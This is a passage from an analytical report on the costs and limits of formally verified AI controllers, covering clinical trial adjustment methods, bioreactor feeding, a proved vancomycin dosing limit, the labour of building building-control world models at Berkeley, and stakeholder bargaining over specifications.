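A faster design tool would not reduce the running costs in the bottom row, because Tufts counts a trial's days from the approval of its protocol, when most of the design work is already done.

The gain from finishing one step early also depends on what else is holding up the trial. Suppose an AI tool finishes the protocol of a phase III trial 30 days early. If hospitals are ready to start, the whole trial runs 30 days earlier and the gain is at least $6.3 million. If hospitals still need months to sign contracts and train staff, the first patient enrols on the same day as before and there is no gain. *Enhancing Patient Centricity and Advancing Innovation in Clinical Research* (2021) reports that it can take eight months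 to open a site after identifying it, that recruitment problems delay over 80 per cent of studies, and that half of all sites enrol one patient or none.

Better trial design can help with recruitment. According to *Improving Protocol Design Feasibility to Drive Drug Development Economics and Performance* (2014), trials with complex protocols take 74 per cent longer than simpler ones. Researchers enrol 59 per cent of the volunteers they screen for complex trials, compared with about 75 per cent for simpler ones. To enrol 300 people, they would have to screen about 510 instead of 400. Some of that difference must reflect harder diseases, but dropping unnecessary tests and entry requirements would probably help, and doing so doesn't require a formal proof.

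### A theorem that holds for any AI model

Needing fewer patients saves time even when recruitment is the bottleneck. Adaptive designs can reduce the number needed by letting researchers stop early or drop a failing treatment under rules fixed in advance. The mathematics controls the false-positive rate, but Mossop, Walmsley and colleagues (2025) stress in *Practical guidance for conducting high-quality and rapid interim analyses* that the saving also depends on staff cleaning the data, analysing them and acting on the results quickly. Savings are harder to achieve in slow diseases, where outcomes take longer to observe. *Evaluating the Impact of Outcome Delay* studied designs that recalculate the number of patients partway through, and found that they beat a fixed design at every length of delay in only one of three cases.

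Prognostic covariate adjustment (PROCOVA) is a closer precedent, because it puts an AI model inside a trial without anyone verifying the model. Developers train the model on past patients to predict how each new patient would fare on a placebo. The researchers then estimate the drug's effect from

outcome = a + b × treatment + c × predicted outcome + error

where b is the effect of the drug. The prediction removes some of the variation between patients that has nothing to do with the drug. Since it uses only data from before treatment, and chance decides who gets the drug, a poor prediction can't systematically favour either group. It just removes less of the variation. In large trials, the false-positive rate therefore stays under control however bad the AI is.

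The European Medicines Agency accepted this argument in its *Qualification opinion for Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA™)* (2022). As a rule of thumb, the number of patients needed falls by a fraction R², where R is the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes. In the developer's re-analysis of an Alzheimer's trial with 402 patients, R was 0.36 for a random forest, a fairly simple model, and 0.43 for a deep learning model. If both correlations are reduced by 10 per cent for caution, the rule gives trials of about 360 and 342 patients, which are 10 and 15 per cent smaller.

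Part of that saving would be available without AI. If patients' baseline test scores had a correlation of 0.3 with the outcome, ordinary adjustment for those scores would already cut the trial to 366 patients, so the deep learning model would save only another 24. If recruiting all 402 took two years, recruiting those 24 would take about 44 days. At the phase III values above, saving that time would be worth $12 million to $17 million.

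The proof also costs little, because one theorem covers every trial of this kind with any model, so it has to be proved only once.

In the developer's simulations, adding the AI prediction to ordinary adjustment reduced the average squared error by 64 per cent when outcomes depended on patients' characteristics in a non-linear way and the past patients were similar to the new ones. The reduction was only 3 per cent when the past patients differed from the new ones, and adding the prediction made no difference when the relationship was simple and linear.

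The agency's terms reflect these limits. It qualified the method for outcomes measured on a continuous scale, such as a memory score. Researchers must train the model on separate data and fix it before the trial begins. They should also test it on another dataset and assume a cautious saving. The trial must remain large enough to reveal side effects. The agency declined to qualify any procedure for building the AI model, so the company remains responsible for how it is built.

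European regulators said at a meeting in May 2026 that they had received few submissions that used such scores, according to minutes published by EFSPI (2026), a federation of statisticians in the drug industry. They disliked scores that nobody could interpret, and some doubted that trials should shrink at all. The industry's statisticians replied that a score used only to improve precision needn't be interpretable. They are right about the false-positive rate, because the theorem also holds for uninterpretable scores. But the regulators also want enough patients to study side effects and subgroups, which the theorem doesn't address.

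American regulators have become more open to methods without such a strong guarantee. Bayesian methods start from a prior estimate, which can include results from earlier studies, and update it as data arrive. If the earlier results were too favourable, a useless drug becomes more likely to pass. The FDA's draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), covers Bayesian methods in the main analysis of a trial. The FDA recommends that companies specify their priors, success criteria and simulations in advance and control error rates when needed, according to Healthcare Economist's summary, *How does FDA recommend using Bayesian Statistics to inform Regulatory Decisionmaking* (2026). The agency expects the methods to be especially useful for rare and childhood diseases, where patients are scarce. Tang and colleagues note that it recognised BOIN,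 a Bayesian design for finding doses, in 2021.

In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI, the FDA asks companies to define what a model is for and to show that it is credible for that use, with more evidence where the risk is greater. A proof could be part of that evidence, but the FDA does not require one.

### Growing drugs in a tank

Many drugs, from penicillin to modern antibodies, come from living cells grown in a tank called a bioreactor. In a *fed-batch* process, operators add sugar and other nutrients over several days and harvest the product at the end. Simple feedback loops control temperature, acidity and oxygen, for example by stirring faster when a sensor detects low oxygen. The feed usually follows a planned schedule, which operators may adjust after testing samples. Too little sugar starves the cells, while too much can make them produce harmful waste or, with penicillin, less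 of the drug.

A basic model of the tank is

dX/dt = μX  and  dS/dt = F − μX/Y

where X is the total mass of cells, S the sugar in the tank, F the sugar added per hour, μ the growth rate and Y the mass of new cells per kilogram of sugar. With plenty of sugar, errors compound as they do in an epidemic. If cells grow at 11 per cent an hour instead of 10, there will be 62 per cent more of them after two days, and they may run out of oxygen. But when operators keep sugar scarce, the cells can grow only as fast as it arrives. New growth is then about Y × F, and a 5 per cent error in Y means only a 5 per cent error in growth. In this respect a fed-batch process suits verification better than biology's reputation suggests.

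The antibody product is harder to model than cell growth. Two batches of the same cells can behave differently under the same schedule, and small changes in conditions can alter an antibody enough to affect how well it works. Laboratories often discover these differences only after testing samples, which makes ARIA's criterion of known science harder to meet.

A *soft sensor* can fill some of the gap by estimating what instruments can't measure directly. In *Industrial AI Robustness Card*, Windmann, Lyashenko and colleagues (2025) used AI to forecast the penicillin concentration in a simulated industrial tank. But the proof for a controller that relies on such a forecast must also cover the forecast's errors. Windmann and colleagues doubt that formal guarantees suit most industrial AI and prefer tests with realistic sensor faults.

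Batches can fail because bacteria get in, equipment breaks, the cells run short of oxygen or the product misses its quality limits. Better feeding can prevent only some of these failures. If a factory makes 50 batches a year worth £2 million each and two fail, it loses £4 million. Based on the consultancy figures that HASH collected for scaling up recipes, this factory would gain £1.2 million a year from 30 per cent fewer rejected batches and £10 million from 10 per cent more yield. Most of the value of better control may therefore come from higher yield. As with the food powder, a safety proof would raise yield only by letting operators run closer to a limit.

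The University of Birmingham and AstraZeneca have an ARIA pilot in this area. The university's project listing, *Safeguarded AI TA3*, describes the pilot as active, running from January 2025 to November 2027, but includes no aims or results. At nearly three years, the pilot is much longer than the 12 to 15 months in ARIA's original call, so the partners may have received an extension or planned a longer project from the start.

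In July 2025 the European Commission consulted on Annex 22, a proposed addition on AI to its good manufacturing practice rules for drugs. For uses critical to patients or product quality, the draft would allow only models that stop learning before they enter service and always give the same output for the same input. A neural network could meet both conditions with or without a proof. Windmann and colleagues expect the EU's AI Act to classify soft sensors that guide production as high-risk, although the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't name drug production.

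### A proved limit on an antibiotic

A dosing controller is one of the few biological examples with a completed proof. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to choose doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys at high concentrations and fail to cure the infection at low ones. They cite a study in which 31.7 per cent of patients suffered kidney damage, which leaves much room for improvement.

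Their model treats the body as a single container. After a dose D, the concentration in the blood at time t is

C(D, t) = D·kₐ / [V(kₐ − kₑ)] × (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt))

where V is the volume the drug spreads through, and kₐ and kₑ are the rates at which the body absorbs and removes it. The concentration rises to a peak of pD/V, where p depends only on the two rates, and then falls. If the blood already contains a concentration c, a new dose is safe in the model as long as

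c + pD/V ≤ C_safe

The doses are far enough apart that the drug level from each one peaks before the next is given, so the levels from all earlier doses are already falling. If every new dose meets the condition, the total stays below the limit until the next dose, and the same argument then applies to that dose and every later one. An automated tool checked that the network always meets the condition, and the proof assistant Rocq checked the rest of the argument. The Rocq proof assumes the tool's result without checking it, because the software connecting them doesn't yet produce a proof certificate.

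The theorem rules out overdoses but not underdoses, so a network that gave almost no antibiotic would satisfy it. Sirman and colleagues trained their network on 50 simulated patients, using doses chosen by simple rules, and did not evaluate how well it treats patients. The model also assumes that patients swallow the drug, but doctors normally give vancomycin intravenously for severe infections because the gut absorbs very little of it.

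Even the simulated patients don't fully match the proof's assumptions. Their volume V is adjusted for age and weight, but the proof uses a standard value because the adjustment would have made the condition too complicated for the tool. If the limit is 20 mg per litre, the blood contains 5 mg per litre, the standard V is 50 litres and p is 0.77, the condition allows a dose of about 970 mg. In a patient whose true volume is 40 litres, that dose raises the concentration to nearly 24 mg per litre, which is over the limit.

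Sirman and colleagues acknowledge that such proofs take a lot of time, which makes them less attractive to industry. In this case, a hospital could use a safety filter instead of verifying the network. One line of code could cap any proposed dose at (C_safe − c)V/p, and the same theorem would then hold for every network. The hospital would still need reliable values of V, kₐ and kₑ for each patient, and would have to update them as the patient's kidneys recovered or failed.

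## Building and maintaining the world model

The vancomycin proof depends on three numbers for each patient. A controller for a building or a power grid depends on many more, and someone has to measure them, decide how wrong they might be and keep them up to date.

The best record of the work needed to build and maintain a world model comes from an office building at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. Between 2020 and 2025, engineers there used model predictive control (MPC) to run the heating, cooling and ventilation, and they estimated how many days of work each task took. Their controller was not formally verified. A verified controller would need everything they built, plus bounds on the model's error, so their estimates are probably a minimum for a verified controller in a similar building.

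### Seven steps

| Step | In the Berkeley office | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Set the boundary | Two floors and four rooftop cooling units, but not the data centre in the same building | Experts who know what could affect the result |
| Choose the variables | Temperature, air flow and power in four zones | AI can draft a list for experts to correct |
| Collect data | Cooling system, electricity meters, weather station, forecasts, extra sensors | AI can write the connecting software, but people install sensors and grant access |
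| Fit the parameters | One to three weeks of records, with most parameters refitted daily | Ordinary software |
| Bound the uncertainty | No guaranteed bound, since an error cost only comfort | Experts, with AI searching for cases they missed |
| Validate | 31 days under the new controller and 27 under the old one | AI can analyse the results, but the building has to run |
| Revise | New filters, broken compressors, wildfire smoke | AI can rewrite the model once someone notices the change |

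The last column is a judgement about current AI, and the Berkeley engineers did the work themselves. Blum, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Field demonstration and implementation analysis of model predictive control*, describe the first version. They modelled each zone like an electrical circuit, in which the walls resist the flow of heat and the air and walls store it. The simplest model of this kind is

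C × dT/dt = (T_out − T)/R + Q

where T is the indoor temperature, T_out the outdoor temperature, C the heat needed to warm the zone by one degree, R the insulation, and Q the heat from people, machines and sunshine minus any cooling. (The Berkeley model had two resistances and two heat stores per zone.) If a zone settles at 10 °C above the outdoor temperature, a 10 per cent error in R shifts the prediction by 1 °C.

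Software can fit R and C overnight, but it is harder to determine how wrong the result could be. The building's rooftop sensors read up to 5 °C too high during the day and 4 °C too low at night, probably because the surfaces around them heated up and cooled down. Elsewhere in the system, a 1 °C error in the temperature of the air entering a cooling unit changed the calculated cooling by 9 per cent of the unit's capacity, and a 3 °C error changed it by 26 per cent.

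The Berkeley optimiser could tolerate some error because it took new measurements and replanned every ten minutes. A proof has to hold for the largest error the model allows. If engineers allow for an error of 5 °C, the controller may have to stay so far from its limits that it saves nothing, but if they allow for only 1 °C, the proof may not apply to the real building. AI can detect that two sensors give different readings, but someone may have to go up to the roof to find out why.

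### A 2 per cent chance that the model is wrong

Let e be the proved limit on the probability of harm in the model. Let d be the probability that the model is inadequate, meaning that the real system does something the model doesn't allow for. Harm can happen while the model is adequate, which has a probability of at most e, or while it is inadequate, which has a probability of at most d. So

probability of harm ≤ e + d

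If e is 0.01 per cent, the limit in the original Safeguarded AI specification, and d is 2 per cent, the total is 2.01 per cent. A proof ten times as strong would lower the total to 2.001 per cent, and a perfect proof would lower it to 2 per cent, but halving d would lower it to 1.01 per cent. A buyer with money for only one improvement should therefore spend it on sensors and tests of the model.

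The sum is an upper limit, and the real risk may be far below it, because a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm. If harm follows in 5 per cent of the cases where the model is inadequate, the limit falls to 0.01 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.11 per cent. A runtime monitor can lower that 5 per cent by handing control to a backup in time. If harm followed in only 0.5 per cent of those cases, the model and the proof would each add 0.01 per cent to the limit, and a better proof would again be worth buying.

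However, the monitor has to detect the right kind of failure. At Berkeley, a watchdog returned the building to its old control system if the new one sent no signal for ten minutes. This worked well when a server failed, but it would not detect a wrong model, because a controller with a wrong model may keep sending commands on time.

### What engineers have spent

Control engineers often cite an estimate that Atam and Helsen made in 2016, which *Nonlinear Moving Horizon Estimation and Model Predictive Control for Buildings* (2022) repeats. It attributes as much as 70 per cent of the effort of setting up MPC in a building to developing the model. Blum and colleagues found no earlier study that had broken down the effort by task, so they estimated it from their own project reports:

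| Work | Person-days | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Studying the building, collecting data, adding sensors | 70 | 29% |
| Developing and connecting the models | 79 | 33% |
| Writing the controller software | 30 | 13% |
| Putting it into service | 60 | 25% |
| Total | 239 | 100% |

The 33 per cent for modelling is much lower than the older estimate suggests, but it excludes the work in the first row, most of which a world model also needs. The two rows together make up 62 per cent. Most of the team were doing this work for the first time, which raised the total, but the total leaves out the cost of developing an existing software package that they used.

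Suppose a day of an engineer's time costs $1,000 and energy for heating and cooling the building costs $1 per square foot a year. The controlled area was 65,000 square feet and the trial cut energy use by about 40 per cent, so the saving would be about $26,000 a year. It would take about nine years to recover the $239,000, before counting the cost of upkeep or a proof.

Outside a research laboratory, there may also be a charge for access to the building's automation system. *Why Has Advanced Commercial HVAC Control Not Yet Achieved Its Promise?* (Henze, Kircher and Braun, 2024) reports an example from the chief executive of the start-up QCoefficient. He or she said the company typically pays about $60,000 for access to change settings in a large building, although providing it might cost the system's supplier $10,000 in labour. That charge would use up more than two years of the saving in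 the example, and cheaper modelling wouldn't reduce it.

An earlier Swiss trial reached a similar conclusion. In *Model Predictive Climate Control of a Swiss Office Building*, Sturzenegger, Gyalistras and colleagues (2016) ran a fully occupied office with MPC for seven months. The controller was reliable and kept people comfortable, and simulations suggested that it used significantly less energy than the previous control system (Blum and colleagues list the saving as 17 per cent). But the researchers judged that lower running costs alone would probably not justify the initial investment in similar buildings.

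According to Blum and colleagues, the Swiss trial estimated the price of new sensors and data services but not the labour cost of building the model. It therefore can't show that modelling costs too much, though people sometimes cite it as proof. The Swiss researchers called that labour the largest uncertainty in the total cost and probably the most decisive barrier. They also thought that better modelling tools and higher energy prices could make the investment worthwhile.

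Henze and colleagues believe few companies have adopted model predictive control (MPC) because its business case is unproven, unattractive or both. They estimate typical savings of 15 to 25 per cent, based on a review of 56 field tests, but describe deployment costs as "hardly understood at all". Siemens ended its work on MPC for commercial buildings around 2016, and Johnson Controls disbanded its team around 2019.

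These figures come from modest buildings, and savings grow with size. The Willis Tower in Chicago, where QCoefficient has worked, has about 60 times the floor area of the Berkeley site. At the same rates, a 40 per cent saving there would be worth $1.6 million a year, which would pay for a model several times as expensive in under a year. A grid operator spending billions a year on fuel can afford still more. It also already has a network model for its current optimiser, so a verified controller would add only the cost of whatever else the proof requires.

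### Filters, compressors and smoke

A model may become inaccurate within months. When staff at Berkeley changed the air filters, the fans needed a different amount of power to move the same air, so the engineers had to adjust the model. A weather service that the controller relied on also had to be replaced. Henze and colleagues also describe trials with homes in Georgia and Alabama, where equipment makers sometimes changed their data formats at short notice.

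Larger changes can make a model dangerous. During a wildfire, the Berkeley building's operators closed the dampers to keep out smoke. The controller malfunctioned because outside air was still available in its model. Engineers then added a wildfire mode that set the available outside air to zero.

Another fault led to a better result. Before a test in spring 2025, one rooftop unit had lost all its cooling and another had lost half. *Implementation Lessons and Future Pathways for Scalable Model Predictive Control* (Zanetti, Blum and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team entered the new limits in the model, and the controller then ran the fans all night to cool the building with outside air before a warm day. The old control system let some zones overheat.

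Designers of a verified controller could avoid redoing the proof after every such change by proving the limit for a range of conditions, such as any cooling capacity from 50 to 100 per cent. The controller would then have to be more cautious all year. Even that proof would not have covered the wildfire unless someone had anticipated closed dampers.

Zanetti and colleagues report that a second round of tests, with changing electricity prices, took 88 person-days. They spent 40 of those days learning the old code, replacing data feeds and adding features such as the wildfire mode. A third round took 27 days. Their conclusion gives a total of 327 days, but this omits the third round, which brings the total to 354. Much of the work in the second and third rounds added new functions. If half of it was upkeep, the building needed about 12 days of upkeep a year. At the assumed rate, that would cost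 $12,000, nearly half of the $26,000 saving.

### Cyc and the collider

The Open Agency plan of 2022, from which the economic proposal grew, called for a model of much more than a building. The nearest precedent is Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in 1984 to write down common sense as logical rules that a computer could reason with. Lenat's *CYC* (1995) reported about a million handwritten rules after 100 person-years of work. Liu, in *Cyc*, puts the totals after 40 years at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, and finds no evidence that the system ever became generally intelligent.

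Each rule was cheap, at less than $7. In 1986 Lenat had estimated that Cyc would need at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and probably twice as much. The higher estimate was about right for the labour, but Cyc ended up with 60 times as many rules as that estimate and was still unfinished. *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) quotes Liu's account of Lenat repeatedly predicting a breakthrough that never came. No one could say how many rules would be enough, because common sense has no boundary and there was no way to measure how much of it the rules covered.

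*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) defends Cyc on the grounds that people can audit every step of its reasoning and trace the source of each piece of knowledge. It proposes combining such a system with language models, which are fluent but unreliable. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that Cyc had little influence on other researchers partly because it was a closed system. Cyc did find commercial uses, such as identifying patients for clinical studies, but MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) indicates that developers had to add specialist knowledge for each new field, even after three decades of work on its general knowledge.

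Dalrymple reportedly expected the full Open Agency model to cost less than the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that cost roughly $5 billion to build, about 25 times as much as Cyc. In the online discussion of the plan, a commenter with years of experience in quantum chemistry objected to the idea that the model only needs to cover "quantum chemistry and higher levels". Simulating how atomic nuclei move in a cube of material one nanometre across can take days on hundreds of processor cores, and a cubic millimetre contains a billion billion such cubes.

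Another participant replied that the model would be a very coarse projection of the world rather than a simulation. That answers the objection about computing power, but a coarse model has to allow for everything it can't rule out. A third participant asked whether a model that covers computers would have to include every undiscovered security flaw. One answer was that the model could reject any action that might exploit such a flaw. This would be safe, but a model that can't identify those actions may reject most of the useful ones too.

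Modelling many sites in detail would also be expensive. The United States has roughly 350,000 commercial buildings of more than 50,000 square feet. At Berkeley's 149 days for data and modelling, and $1,000 a day, modelling their heating and cooling would cost about $52 billion, or as much as ten colliders. At five days each, it would cost under $2 billion. A world model may not need that much detail, but its cost can't be compared with the collider's until someone specifies how much it does need. The comparison matters little for a single grid or factory, where the owner can set the model's boundary and check the model against meter readings.

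### Parts, languages and AI

Reusing parts of old models can cut the cost. The time required at Berkeley fell from 239 days to 88 and then 27, but all three projects were in the same building. Zanetti and colleagues warn that modelling and optimisation would probably be a comparable burden in additional buildings. *Online Model Estimation for Predictive Thermal Control of Buildings* (2016) reports that building models traditionally took months to produce, and that predictions from design-stage models could differ from actual energy use by up to 40 per cent.

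Automated model set-up doesn't always work at a new site. *Semi-automated Thermal Envelope Model Setup for Adaptive Model Predictive Control* (2023) describes an earlier tool that generated models from a building's digital plans. The tool was difficult to transfer because its developers had hard-coded the link between the plans and the building's data system. The 2023 study proposes a more automatic set-up that refits the model only when an event triggers it. Henze and colleagues suggest starting with mid-sized buildings, since many have standard rooftop units that one model might fit.

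A shared language for describing equipment would also help. In their third project, the Berkeley team described the building in a standard format called ASHRAE 223, so that software could look up each sensor instead of relying on names typed into the code. The description took 10 days to write and 7 to connect, and it replaced hundreds of lines of code. But in a functional test in March 2025, some queries took minutes or hours, which is too slow for a controller that plans every ten minutes. The engineers recommend running the queries once and saving the answers in a table.

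Ammann's thesis has a more ambitious version of this idea. The programme is funding a common foundation on which people can combine differential equations, random processes and other kinds of model, and a database that records every change and who made it. Ammann compares the goal to the relational model of 1970, which most business databases still use. If it works, people could combine one team's grid model with another's weather model without months of translation, though both models could still be wrong.

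The largest reduction may come from AI that writes the models. Zanetti and colleagues propose a team of AI agents in which one would read equipment lists and drawings, another would assemble the model from tested templates, a third would try it in simulation, and a fourth would monitor it in operation. They have not tested this team, and they worry that the monitoring agent would make the same kinds of mistakes as the agents whose work it checks.

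If AI did 90 per cent of the modelling and software work on the first Berkeley project and half of the data work, and putting the controller into service took as much effort as before, the total would fall from 239 days to 106. These assumptions are optimistic, so this saving is a rough upper limit. It would shorten the payback period in the earlier example from nine years to four. Most of the remaining work would be dealing with equipment and people.

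AI can write the code. Ammann cites a 2026 test in which Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a job that would have taken human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. Newer models are stronger. But in that test the AI was copying an existing program, so its work could be checked against the original's outputs. A world model has to be checked against the physical system it represents.

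An AI-written model can follow the rules of the modelling language, contain no contradictions and match all past data, yet still be wrong. The AI agents that formalised clinical trial rules could pass verification without agreeing on what a text meant. Agreement with a physical system has to be tested separately, because more checking of the text can't establish it.

The fans at Berkeley show why past data may not be enough to check a model. On warm days, the old control system ran them almost constantly at about 80 per cent of their design flow. If fan power rises with the square of the air flow in one AI-written model and with the cube in another, both can match the records at 80 per cent. At 50 per cent, the first predicts 39 per cent of the earlier power and the second 24 per cent. The new controller ran the fans at about half flow, and lower fan power was its main source of savings.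 A better controller often saves money by operating in conditions that the old one avoided, where there are few data to check the model.

Engineers can avoid writing a model. Henze and colleagues describe a method from a Swiss federal laboratory that optimises directly from past measurements and has saved money in field tests. It could remove much of the modelling cost, but regulators would have no written assumptions to inspect, and its underlying theory covers only linear systems without randomness.

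### Waiting for winter

The remaining option is to run the fans at half flow and measure how they behave. The Swiss researchers noted that while people are using a building, such experiments may be possible only at weekends. They doubted that weekends would be enough for a building that stores heat in its concrete and responds slowly. Even if an AI can write a thousand candidate models in a day, it must still wait for the weekend to test them against the building when experiments are restricted in this way.

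Berkeley's first trial ran from October to December in mild weather, so it couldn't show how the controller would perform in summer. The controller was in control for 104 days over the five years. Even that much field testing is unusual. Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, counted 90 papers on MPC for buildings that included a field test and 2,148 that did not. Zanetti and colleagues note that only 17 of the 2,892 studies in that review, which also covers reinforcement learning, ran for more than 30 days in a large occupied commercial building.

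Testing takes longest when d has to be very small. Suppose engineers check each day whether the building stayed within the range the model allows, and suppose the days are independent. To be 95 per cent sure that the model is inadequate on fewer than 2 per cent of days, they need about 150 days without a failure. To be equally sure that d is below 0.01 per cent, the same as e, they need about 30,000 days without a failure, or 82 years.

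Supporters have some good replies. Grid operators already hold years of meter readings, and engineers can rule out many errors with settled physics instead of waiting for a failure. They can also disconnect equipment on purpose to see how the rest responds. A supplier can test many sites at once, so a hundred identical buildings would accumulate 30,000 days in about ten months. But those days wouldn't be independent, because a heatwave that pushes one building outside what its model covers would probably do the same to its neighbours.

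## Agreeing the specification with the people affected

The specification has to settle questions such as how much risk of a blackout a household should accept in return for a lower bill. Engineers can measure how a building or a power line behaves, but they cannot answer these questions by measurement, and the people who would bear the risk may disagree about the answers.

### One town, four parties

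Suppose an electricity network operator wants a verified controller to run a small town's supply lines closer to their limits, which would postpone an expensive upgrade. On a few winter evenings the lines couldn't carry enough power, and the controller would have to reduce somebody's supply. The town has a hospital, a glass factory and 3,000 households.

The operator first has to find everyone who could lose from these decisions. Its customer list is a good start, but it may not show which households include someone on a ventilator, and it leaves out tenants whose landlords pay the bill.

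The parties then turn their concerns into terms that the world model can represent. With invented limits, the result might be:

| Party | Concern | Measurable version |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Patients must not lose power | At most a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of an outage that outlasts the generators' fuel |
| Factory | A sudden cut would ruin the furnace | At least 60 minutes' warning |
| Households | The same people shouldn't always go without | No street loses power more than twice a year, or for over two hours |
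| Operator | The controller has to be worth running | The upgrade can wait at least five years |

Each translation loses some information. Two hours without heating is a nuisance for most households but dangerous for a newborn baby, yet the household limit is the same whether or not a baby lives there.

Someone also has to choose the numbers in the specification. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) suggests procedures based on the median, which limit the influence of extreme or tactical answers. If five residents propose yearly limits of 1, 2, 4, 5 and 8 hours without power, the median is 4. The first resident can't lower it by demanding zero, although that would lower the average. According to the paper, there is no known work on choosing what to measure and where to set the limits at the same time. The median also depends on who votes. If every customer in the town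 had one vote, the households would outvote the hospital by 3,000 to 1.

A single number describes the risk of rare disasters poorly, so ARIA's October 2024 call for research on these social questions proposed adapting the risk curves used in nuclear energy and aviation. Such a curve shows how often people will tolerate an accident that kills at least a given number of people. A version for blackouts might allow a power cut to 100 or more homes once a year, but to all 3,000 only once in 200 years. To draw the curve, people have to decide how much worse one large blackout is than many small ones.

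### Who goes without first?

The town could treat the hospital's limit as fixed, so that every option has to meet it. The factory and the households still have to agree on whose supply the controller reduces first. Suppose they have three options, with these yearly gains after subtracting the cost of interruptions:

| Option | Factory | Households | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the factory first | £20,000 | £100,000 | £120,000 |
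| Take turns | £50,000 | £60,000 | £110,000 |
| Cut households first | £80,000 | £20,000 | £100,000 |

The mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for such cases in 1950. Each party has a *fallback*, which is what it would get if the talks failed. The Nash bargaining solution is the option with the highest value of

(factory's gain − factory's fallback) × (households' gain − households' fallback)

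In thousands of pounds, the products for three different pairs of fallbacks are:

| Fallbacks | Factory first | Take turns | Households first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both get nothing | 2,000 | **3,000** | 1,600 |
| Factory gets 40, households nothing | Factory refuses | 600 | **800** |
| Factory gets nothing, households 45 | **1,100** | 750 | Households refuse |

If neither side has anything to fall back on, they take turns. If the factory could make £40,000 a year by installing a battery and dealing with someone else, the cuts shift to the households, even if it never buys the battery. If an existing rule would give the households £45,000 without a deal, the factory goes first. (If the parties could mix the options, the result would move more gradually.)

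The rule doesn't require anyone to decide whether a pound matters more to a household than to a factory. Counting the households' gains in pence would multiply every product in the same row by 100 and leave the winner unchanged. But the rule takes the fallbacks as given, and they may be unfair because the factory can afford a battery and most households can't.

Other rules would give different results. Maximising the total gain leads to reducing the factory first, whatever the fallbacks are, while maximising the smaller of the two gains leads to taking turns. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that such rules express different moral priorities, and that high-stakes uses may need public participation to justify the choice of rule. The parties therefore have to agree on the rule as well as the result.

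Voting doesn't avoid the problem. If a third of the town prefers A to B to C, a third B to C to A, and a third C to A to B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) traces modern social choice theory to Kenneth Arrow, who proved in 1951 that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Arrow's result doesn't apply to Nash's rule, which uses the size of each party's gain, but parties can exaggerate their gains and fallbacks. In a 2026 thesis, Ammann asks for bargaining methods that work when this information is partial or uncertain.

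A payment between the parties can make agreement easier. If the controller reduces the factory's supply first and the households pay the factory £40,000 out of their £100,000, each side gains £60,000. The factory does better than it would if they took turns, and the households do no worse. The operator could arrange the payment through its charges. A payment would be poor protection for the patient on a ventilator, who needs a limit like the hospital's.

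### Trying it on awkward cases

Before accepting the specification, the parties should try it on cases that might break it. If a line fails without warning, the controller may be unable both to give the factory an hour's notice and to keep the hospital supplied. The table of concerns doesn't settle which should take priority.

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes two useful checks, developed for software. A specification is *sound* if it accepts everything people would accept, and *complete* if it rejects everything they would reject. "Every household gets notice of a cut" is incomplete, because a controller that sent notices could satisfy it while cutting off the whole town every night. "Never cut off a household" is unsound if residents would accept a short cut to keep the hospital running.

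Experts miss such gaps too. Reviewers gave a "strong" rating to one specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. Automated tests later showed that a program that always returns an empty list would also satisfy the specification.

The parties also have to agree on when to reopen the specification. If 500 households install heat pumps or the factory closes, the old specification may no longer suit anyone, and the engineers may have to redo the proof for the new one.

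### Lungs and kidneys

The best-documented comparison is continuous distribution, an American reform of organ allocation. It replaces a series of priority categories with a single score, a weighted sum of factors such as urgency, expected survival, biological disadvantages and the distance an organ must travel. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which writes the rules, adopted the framework in December 2018, according to its 2021 board paper on lungs.

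One of the two ways committees weighed the factors was *revealed preference analysis*, which works out which weights best reproduce the decisions of an existing policy. Under an earlier lung allocation policy, closeness between donor and recipient made up 81 per cent of the score, according to slides from Optum Health Education (2022). This result described the committee's past practice but didn't establish what it ought to do. *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy* also notes that the committee wanted to add factors, such as a patient's height, that the old policy ignored.

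In the *analytic hierarchy process*, people compare two factors at a time. Suppose someone rates urgency twice as important as survival, and survival three times as important as distance. If they also rate urgency six times as important as distance, the weights are 60, 30 and 10 per cent. If they say four times instead, their answers conflict, and a common averaging method gives about 56, 32 and 12 per cent.

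After two rounds of simulation, the board unanimously approved the lung policy in December 2021, according to UNOS, the contractor that ran the network. The board's president said that thousands of clinicians, patients and members of the public had contributed and "agreed overwhelmingly". The policy took effect on 9 March 2023, according to HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network. That was more than four years after the board adopted the framework.

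In July 2023 officials discovered that the simulations used to test the policy hadn't screened out incompatible blood types. HRSA's *Early Lung Monitoring Report Shows Increase in Transplants* found that transplants for patients with blood type O fell from 308 in the period before the change to 276 in the period after it, although transplants rose overall. The board corrected the policy that September.

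The weights didn't last either. One aim of the reform was to reduce the role of geography, and the median distance between donor and transplant hospitals rose from 193 to 344 nautical miles. More organs also went to patients out of the official order. In May 2026 HRSA announced that emergency changes to the weights, meant to reduce travel, were in force. Patient groups had already objected, in a letter published by the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), that officials appeared to have overridden the lung committee's unanimous advice.

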